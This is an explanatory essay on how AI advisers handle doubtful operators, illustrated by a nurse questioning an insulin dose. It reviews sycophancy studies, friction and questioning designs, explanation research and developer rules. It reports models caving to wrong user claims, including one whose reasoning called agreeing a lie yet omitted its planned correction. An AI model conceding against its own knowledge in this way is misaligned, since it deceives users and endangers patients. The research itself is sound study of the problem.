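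In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held to this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the right answer in 50–89% of the cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question. In those cases the model gave in despite having the right answer, so better medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of yielding.

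These conversations measure how often a model gives in to a wrong objection, but not how often it accepts a sound one, because the user was always wrong. A model that ignored everything its user wrote would have scored perfectly. Few nurses would argue over a dose for 25 turns, but one might raise the same doubt every evening for a week with an adviser that keeps a record of past conversations.

Tang and colleagues found that the models' positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain challenges. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that emotional appeals were no more effective than repeating the claim. Their result is better evidence about the appeals themselves, because they tested every type of pressure on the same questions with fixed scripts. Tang and colleagues' simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have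 used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. But a scripted appeal may be weaker than one that responds to the conversation. When Tang and colleagues replaced their simulated user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%.

Yang and colleagues found that how hard a claim was to check, and whether agreeing with it would break a rule the model had learned in training, mattered far more than how the user argued. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the user's position at these rates:

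| What the user pushed | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refutable with one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refutable only by combining many clues | 29.7% |
| A personal choice with no right answer | 77.0% |

On the hardest puzzles, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. Deferring to a confident person on a problem one can't solve is often reasonable, so the overall concession rate counts sensible deference along with caving to pressure. Two of the models were also tested on these puzzles at the maximum reasoning setting, and neither ever conceded.

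More reasoning would help an insulin adviser that had misread the patient's chart or made an arithmetic error. It wouldn't reveal that the patient had vomited his lunch, because the chart, unlike a puzzle, doesn't contain all the information needed.

### What these tests leave out

The largest gap between these experiments and the ward is that the simulated users had no private facts, like the missing lunch, that bore on the right answer. In Basta and colleagues' study, the instruction to revise only on evidence made an exception for facts that only the user could know, but none of the test questions depended on such facts. The case for listening to a nurse depends on her knowing something the adviser doesn't, and these experiments never tested a model in that situation.

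In most of these tests, the user also pushed for a particular answer, which the model could either check or agree with. A nurse who says only "I'm not sure about this one" offers no such answer. Chang's "rethink" prompt is closest to her remark, but no model newer than GPT-5.2 was tested with it.

The tests also don't reward models for probing or pausing. The models Basta and colleagues tested asked a clarifying question in about 17% of conversations, but the scripted user never answered. They asked less often when the user cited a textbook (9%) than when the user simply disagreed (19%), although a model that can't open the book has an obvious reason to ask about it.

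Separately from their main score, Mishra and colleagues recorded whether the models asked a carer what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. When carers of older people requested worse care, the models did this in 12.6% of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate. In conversations where the advice stayed appropriate, they did it in 17.5% of the final replies.

Wang's auditors could escalate a case to a manager or partner before deciding, which is a kind of pause. After a bare challenge from the partner, nine of the twelve set-ups switched to escalating in at most 8% of trials. Wang didn't assess whether escalating would have led to a better estimate.

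None of these experiments gives a model credit for asking a useful question or suggesting a second opinion at the right time. If an insulin adviser in Basta and colleagues' test asked a doubtful nurse, "Has he eaten today?", the simulated nurse would ignore the question and repeat her demand. The adviser would get the same score as one that had answered "twelve units" again.

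## Designs and written rules for advisers that slow down

Designers have built and tested AI systems that ask questions, pause or hold back their answers. As in the tests of medical diagnosis, slowing down seems to help mainly when it reveals a fact the adviser or operator was missing.

### Positive friction in conversation

Developers usually try to make conversations with AI systems quick and smooth. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, argue that this encourages people to accept answers uncritically. They propose "positive friction", which means deliberately slowing a conversation to get a better result later, and they sort it into five types. The examples from the ward are invented:

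| Type | What the speaker does | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States something they had taken for granted | "I'm assuming he'll eat all his supper." |
| Reflective pause | Stops to think or check | "Let me look at his last reading again." |
| Reinforcement | Repeats an earlier statement for emphasis | "As I said, twelve units." |
| Overspecification | Gives more detail than anyone asked for | "That's twelve units of the fast-acting insulin, in one injection." |
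| Probing | Asks a question | "Has he eaten today?" |

Repeating a recommendation counts as friction on this list, but an adviser that repeated one in response to a nurse's doubt would be pressuring her. An adviser can therefore slow an operator down without learning what bothers her.

İnan and colleagues tested three of the five types on two kinds of task. In one, an assistant booked hotels, restaurants and other services for users with particular requirements. In the other, an agent did household chores in a simulated home described in text.

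| Friction used | Booking tasks completed | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Assumption reveal | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Overspecification | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Probing | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

Probing helped most with the chores. Without friction, the agent had no contact with the user, so it presumably had to find out by trial and error what the user could have told it. Asking questions reduced the average number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1. But an agent that used all three types did worse than one that never spoke. İnan and colleagues think it ran out of steps, because talking counted towards the simulation's limit.

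GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the users in these tests, so no real person could get bored or annoyed. The researchers also gave the simulated user its goals in advance. The results support asking for missing information, but they don't show what happens when a person is uneasy and can't say why.

### Questions instead of answers

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company that began as a government unit, compared an AI that gave answers with one that asked questions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment that August with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. They worked through scenarios designed to trigger common errors of judgment. BIT assigned them at random to four groups:

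- One group had no AI.
- A second could choose to chat with "Pip", a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering.
- The fourth also had to send a message, but BIT had told this version of Pip to withhold answers and encourage reflection. Its instructions included sample questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?"

Four of the scenarios tested well-known biases. In the sunk cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the library was offering a better room for free. Some had paid the hotel $300 and others $30, but the amount shouldn't have affected their choice because they couldn't get the money back.

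In the outcome bias scenario, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Some participants read that the passenger caught the flight, and others read that a truck delayed the taxi and the passenger missed the flight. BIT measured how many more people switched to the less reliable route after the bad result.

In the anchoring scenario, participants saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before they guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day (about 9,900). The decoy scenario offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription at the higher price, which makes the bundle look like a bargain.

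The last scenario was a moral dilemma. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by shoving a man in front of it.

| Effect measured | No AI | Pip gives answers | Pip asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra people who kept the hotel room after paying more | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra people who switched route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
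| Anchoring: shift in the median guess | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Moral dilemma: gap in approval between switching and shoving | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points |

When participants had to consult Pip and it could give answers, it clearly reduced three of the biases. It made the decoy effect worse, apparently because it could spot the decoy and then recommend the subscription the decoy was meant to sell. When the chat was optional, the only bias it clearly reduced was anchoring.

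The questioning version had a clear effect only on the moral dilemma, where people judged the two cases more alike. BIT suggests the questions made them notice the similarities. Their more consistent answers were not necessarily better, since many philosophers see a moral difference between diverting a train and using a man's body to stop it.

Both groups that had to use Pip took just under ten minutes, compared with six for the group without AI. One version reduced biases and the other mostly didn't, so the delay can't explain the improvement. Neither version taught people to avoid the errors. When BIT took the chatbot away and gave everyone new sunk cost and decoy problems, the groups did about equally well.

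These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to get answers from Pip and 65% of those who got questions. BIT calculated that some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse if the people who left differed greatly from those who stayed.

Questions also had little chance to help in this experiment. All the relevant facts about the hotel and the taxi were on the screen, so Pip could learn nothing from the participants, but an adviser may have something to learn from the nurse. Pip's questions were meant to make people think harder in general, whereas the answer to "Has he eaten today?" is a particular fact that could change the dose.

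### "Look here" or "play this"

An adviser can also point to a problem without solving it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but didn't suggest a move. They played the remaining games without help.

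Showing players the best move helped most at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who copies a strong move may not understand the plan behind it, and so may not know how to continue. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

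The flags improved the immediate move less than showing the move did, but they also led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% as much benefit from a flag as from seeing the move. Less experienced players gained less and often needed more explicit help.

A nurse who gives twelve units of insulin because the adviser recommended them may be unprepared if the patient's blood sugar starts falling at bedtime. If the adviser had displayed the flag "Check what he's eaten before this dose", she would at least know what the dose depended on. A new graduate might need both the flag and the recommended dose.

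The AI's chess moves were extremely accurate, and both players can see everything on a chessboard. The experiment therefore shows that good advice can leave people less ready for the next decision, but it does not show whether flags help them catch bad advice. Players can also infer from a flag that there is something to find in that position, whereas a flag on every insulin dose would not single out any dose.

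### The adviser's reasons and the operator's reasons

A hospital that wants careful decisions might instruct its AI adviser to "surface reasons". A developer could take this to mean that the adviser should explain the dose it recommends, or that it should ask why the nurse is hesitating. Asking may give the adviser information it lacks, whereas explaining only passes on information it already has.

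In a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, adding written rationales to an AI's recommendations made evaluators more likely to follow them but did not improve their decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real entries to a global health competition, which produced 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

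An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4 made the recommendations and that 72 of the evaluators were experts. On criteria that depended on personal judgment, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts were no more resistant to the AI's recommendations than the other evaluators.

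Evaluators who clicked around more after the AI recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override the recommendation, particularly when they had a rationale. This may mean that a rationale helps people who are already checking. But the researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked, and some evaluators may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

The versions of the study differ on how much the AI helped. In the conference paper, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against bad advice. Recommendations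 counted as right or wrong based on the judgment of an expert panel (four people, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*), since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

Other experiments have also found that explanations are more persuasive than useful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without substantially changing their accuracy. It also found some early evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show people got better at telling good advice from bad. If advice is usually right, people can score better just by following it more often.

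Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they used an AI tool for planning nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations and spent time looking at them, but looked less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence didn't change significantly.

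But explanations can help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools:

| | AI's answer only | AI's answer with its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Recovered when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

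People given explanations accepted more good answers and recovered from more bad ones. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. An expert screening a health venture can't check a prediction about its prospects this way.

The insulin dose falls somewhere in between. If the adviser has misread the patient's weight, an explanation that includes the weight could expose the mistake. The explanation can't reveal the lost lunch, so the adviser should show the few facts it used and also ask what is missing.

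### Asking first, or showing both sides

Some designers try to protect the operator's judgment by changing when she sees the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. One made participants decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

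On the ward, the adviser could ask the nurse what dose she expects before it recommends twelve units. If she answers "about eight", she has reached her figure without seeing the machine's, and she can examine why the two differ. The method would be tiresome for routine doses, and some nurses may defend a figure more stubbornly once they have committed to it.

Another approach, which researchers call "evaluative AI", is to show the evidence for and against each option and leave out the recommendation, or put it last. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants estimated how likely a house was to have a low, medium or high price. One version of a prediction tool showed them how strongly each feature counted for or against a price range, but hid its own prediction. An insulin adviser could similarly list high readings as a reason for a larger dose and an uncertain appetite as a reason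 for a smaller one.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evaluative AI did not improve decisions compared with no AI or other kinds of AI support. Participants who used it also took significantly longer than those who had no AI or only a recommendation. The paper suggests that the format of the explanations may have been partly to blame. Like an explanation, a list of evidence can't include facts the adviser doesn't have.

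According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues have suggested testing future systems that give reasons both for and against. Giving both would at least make it harder for a fluent one-sided argument to end the discussion.

### What developers' written rules cover

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The best known are Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times during 2025. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, an exploratory note with "very tentative" conclusions, proposes text that developers could add to such documents. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in April 2026.

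All three documents favour the user's autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and responsibilities. OpenAI allows its models to push back politely but expects them to respect the user's final decision. Forethought's draft describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". Under the draft, the AI should normally help users even with things it disagrees with, because the decision is theirs.

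Anthropic, OpenAI and Forethought also agree that respecting a decision doesn't require flattery. Anthropic asks Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken, and to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic. Forethought gives the most practical advice for an adviser facing a doubtful nurse: "State your view, give your reason, and move on." An adviser that followed this wouldn't produce the escalating arguments that consultants got from GPT-4.

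The documents differ more on pausing. Anthropic's guidance mostly covers tasks that Claude carries out itself, where it should consider checking with a person before a destructive step. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the time a clarifying question takes. Forethought's draft focuses on the person's decision. When the stakes are unusually high, the AI would question whether the person should decide quickly, alone or with only the information available.

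Forethought's draft has no rule for a user who hesitates. It covers what an AI should do when it disagrees with the user, but in the nurse's case the user doubts the AI's advice. General principles about autonomy and honesty aren't enough either, because an adviser could respect the nurse's final decision and avoid flattery without ever asking what was bothering her.

Forethought also tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

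| Person asking for advice | How the models responded, in Forethought's judgment |
|---|---|
| Head of an AI company whose safety team wants a pause | Fairly badly, with long analyses that rarely questioned how the decision was being made |
| Legislative aide choosing which health bills to prioritise | Better, though at most they mentioned an important pandemic bill in passing |
| OpenAI executive dividing computing power between teams | Too opinionated and too absorbed in detail |
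| Product manager who wants a change of career | Acceptably, but with too little interest in why |

In an informal trial, Forethought compared models' answers with the ones it had hoped for and found that the models tended to start analysing before they had enough context. Developers have released newer models since April, but the result fits the tests of carers' requests, where models seldom asked what the patient wanted.

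Forethought's own example answers show how hard it is to ask the right number of questions. The ideal reply to the head of the AI company contains eleven, ending with "how are you doing?" Someone under that much stress might answer only one or two. In the better example, for the OpenAI executive, the AI asks whether the meeting is the right way to decide, accepts the executive's explanation that there is no time for a longer process, and gives its advice.

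### A worked example for the nurse

The exchange below is an illustration built from the evidence, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

The adviser recommends twelve units and shows the patient's last three readings next to the figure. The nurse says, "I'm not sure about this one." The adviser asks one open question: "What have you noticed about him since lunch that might not be in his chart?"

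She looks over and sees the basin. "He threw up his lunch," she says, "and I doubt he'll manage supper." The adviser checks the dose against this before it replies, "That changes my recommendation. I suggested twelve units because I assumed he'd kept his lunch down and would eat supper. Please hold the dose, recheck his sugar now and ask his doctor what to give him if he can't eat."

The adviser doesn't guess at eight units to please her. It also records that the change came from the nurse's observation, so that the doctor won't count it twice.

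The question may not reveal a reason for the nurse's doubt. Suppose the nurse checks at the bedside and reports, "He ate everything. It just seems like a lot." The adviser checks the dose again and replies, "I still recommend twelve, because I had assumed a normal lunch. About one in twenty of my doses is wrong, so your doubt could still be right. You can hold the dose and ask the charge nurse to look at him with you."

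At this point the adviser needs a stopping rule, because a series of polite questions can become another way of pressing. If it kept asking "What makes you say that?", the nurse might give the injection just to end the conversation. The rule could be:

1. Ask one question. Ask another only if her answer raises a specific fact that could change the dose, such as how much of his supper he ate.
2. State once whether the recommendation has changed, and why. Don't repeat the argument.
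3. If she is still unsure, suggest a second person and don't ask her for a reason.
4. If she refuses, accept it, tell her what to watch for and let her know that the doctor will hear about it.
5. Raise the matter again only if there is new information, such as a higher reading.

The limit on repetition works like the two-challenge rule. For the second step, the adviser has to redo the calculation with her answer included, as well as follow an instruction to revise only on evidence.

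### When the questions aren't worth the time

Advisers that slow down could annoy nurses and waste their time, and some evidence supports this concern. More than a third of the people BIT assigned to the questioning chatbot didn't finish. However, almost as many dropped out of the version that gave answers, so the compulsory chat and the wait for replies probably caused most of the dropouts. The poor ratings for cognitive forcing show that people can dislike a design that helps them, but a hospital still has to get nurses to use it.

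As a rough estimate, if each exchange takes 30 seconds and the adviser asks only when a nurse hesitates, the 220 hesitations per 1,000 recommendations on the invented ward would take 110 minutes. Thirty of those hesitations are about wrong doses, so the nurses would spend 3 minutes 40 seconds for each wrong dose they had doubted. If the questions uncovered only half of these wrong doses, each one caught would take a little over seven minutes, which seems a good use of time for insulin but not for a skin cream.

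The usual reply is to keep such questions for high-stakes decisions, as Forethought proposes. This is sensible, but some high-stakes decisions leave no time for a conversation. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a mid-air collision warning system, which should simply tell pilots which way to turn. A question is worth asking when a mistake could do serious harm, a short delay wouldn't, and the operator may know something that could change the answer.

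A supper dose of insulin usually meets all three conditions. A hospital could decide in advance which other treatments meet them, starting with the lists of high-alert medicines that many hospitals already keep. For treatments that don't, the adviser can give its figure and let the nurse change it without comment.
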